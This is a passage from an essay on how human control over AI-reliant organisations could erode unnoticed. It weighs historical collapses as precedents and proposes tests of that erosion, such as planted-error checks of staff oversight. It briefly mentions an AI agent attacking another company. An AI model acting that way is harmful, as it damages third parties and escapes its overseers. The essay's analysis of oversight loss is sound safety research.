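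Break-ins and other dramatic incidents may also draw attention away from slower changes. A Maya farmer could not have missed a three-year drought, but might have missed the drying trend behind it. A ministry that stops training its own analysts does not get the headlines and investigation that follow when an AI agent attacks another company. But incidents may also make people look more closely at everything else. The August pauses followed an incident, so they do not show whether a slower loss would have prompted the same response.

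### How far the old collapses count as precedent

The argument for using these cases does not depend on a population crash on Rapa Nui. People in several of these societies dealt sensibly with immediate problems while a larger loss continued. The Norse turned to seal, which left them more exposed to a failed hunt, and farmers on Rapa Nui built rock gardens that may have made the missing forest easier to accept. None of these people had to be stupid for this to happen, and a modern company could likewise respond well to every quarterly problem while a larger loss continues.

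None of the cases firmly establishes that a society collapsed because it failed to notice a slow decline. Diamond's guess about Rapa Nui's forest was reasonable, but he was probably wrong about its population. The Norse and the Maya clearly noticed much of what was happening to them. Citing these societies as proof that humanity could gradually lose control without noticing means using a disputed explanation of the past to support an uncertain forecast. The differences in speed and record-keeping weaken the comparison further.

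The objections are stronger against the claim that nobody will notice drift caused by AI. The cases are more useful as examples of specific mistakes to check for, such as measuring the sheep but not the soil. People can learn from these mistakes without believing that drift will always go unnoticed.

Researchers could look for unnoticed drift directly. The table lists some observations that would help to separate it from the other two failures.

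| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Workers recall making far fewer decisions three years ago than records show they made | Unnoticed drift through habituation |
| People returning after a long absence see a loss of human control that their colleagues missed | Unnoticed drift through habituation |
| Surveys show steady confidence in human oversight while staff catch fewer planted errors | Unnoticed drift through a misleading measure |
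| Managers describe the loss accurately but say they cannot stop before their competitors do | Coordination failure |
| An organisation decides to switch off an AI system and finds that it can no longer work without it | Loss of the means to act |
| A law names the long-term loss and sets a limit before any disaster has happened | Awareness, and some ability to agree |

The test with planted errors would be particularly useful because it does not depend on people's memories or on an AI system's assessment of its own role. Researchers would give staff a known number of wrong answers mixed in with right ones, and repeat the test each year with errors of the same difficulty. If staff caught 80 per cent of the errors one year and 50 per cent three years later, they would have lost part of their ability to supervise the system, however well it was performing.

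A hospital or ministry could also work without AI for one day a year and record what went wrong. This would cost money, and managers might be tempted to cancel the day if the previous one went well.

Believers in unnoticed drift should say in advance which results would change their minds. Christiano allows for misdirected reform, real disagreement among experts and a vague public sense that something is wrong. Almost any public debate about AI would fit that description, including one in which people had understood the danger and were slowly dealing with it. If staff kept catching planted errors and organisations could still manage without their AI systems, the lack of public alarm would suggest there was little cause for alarm.
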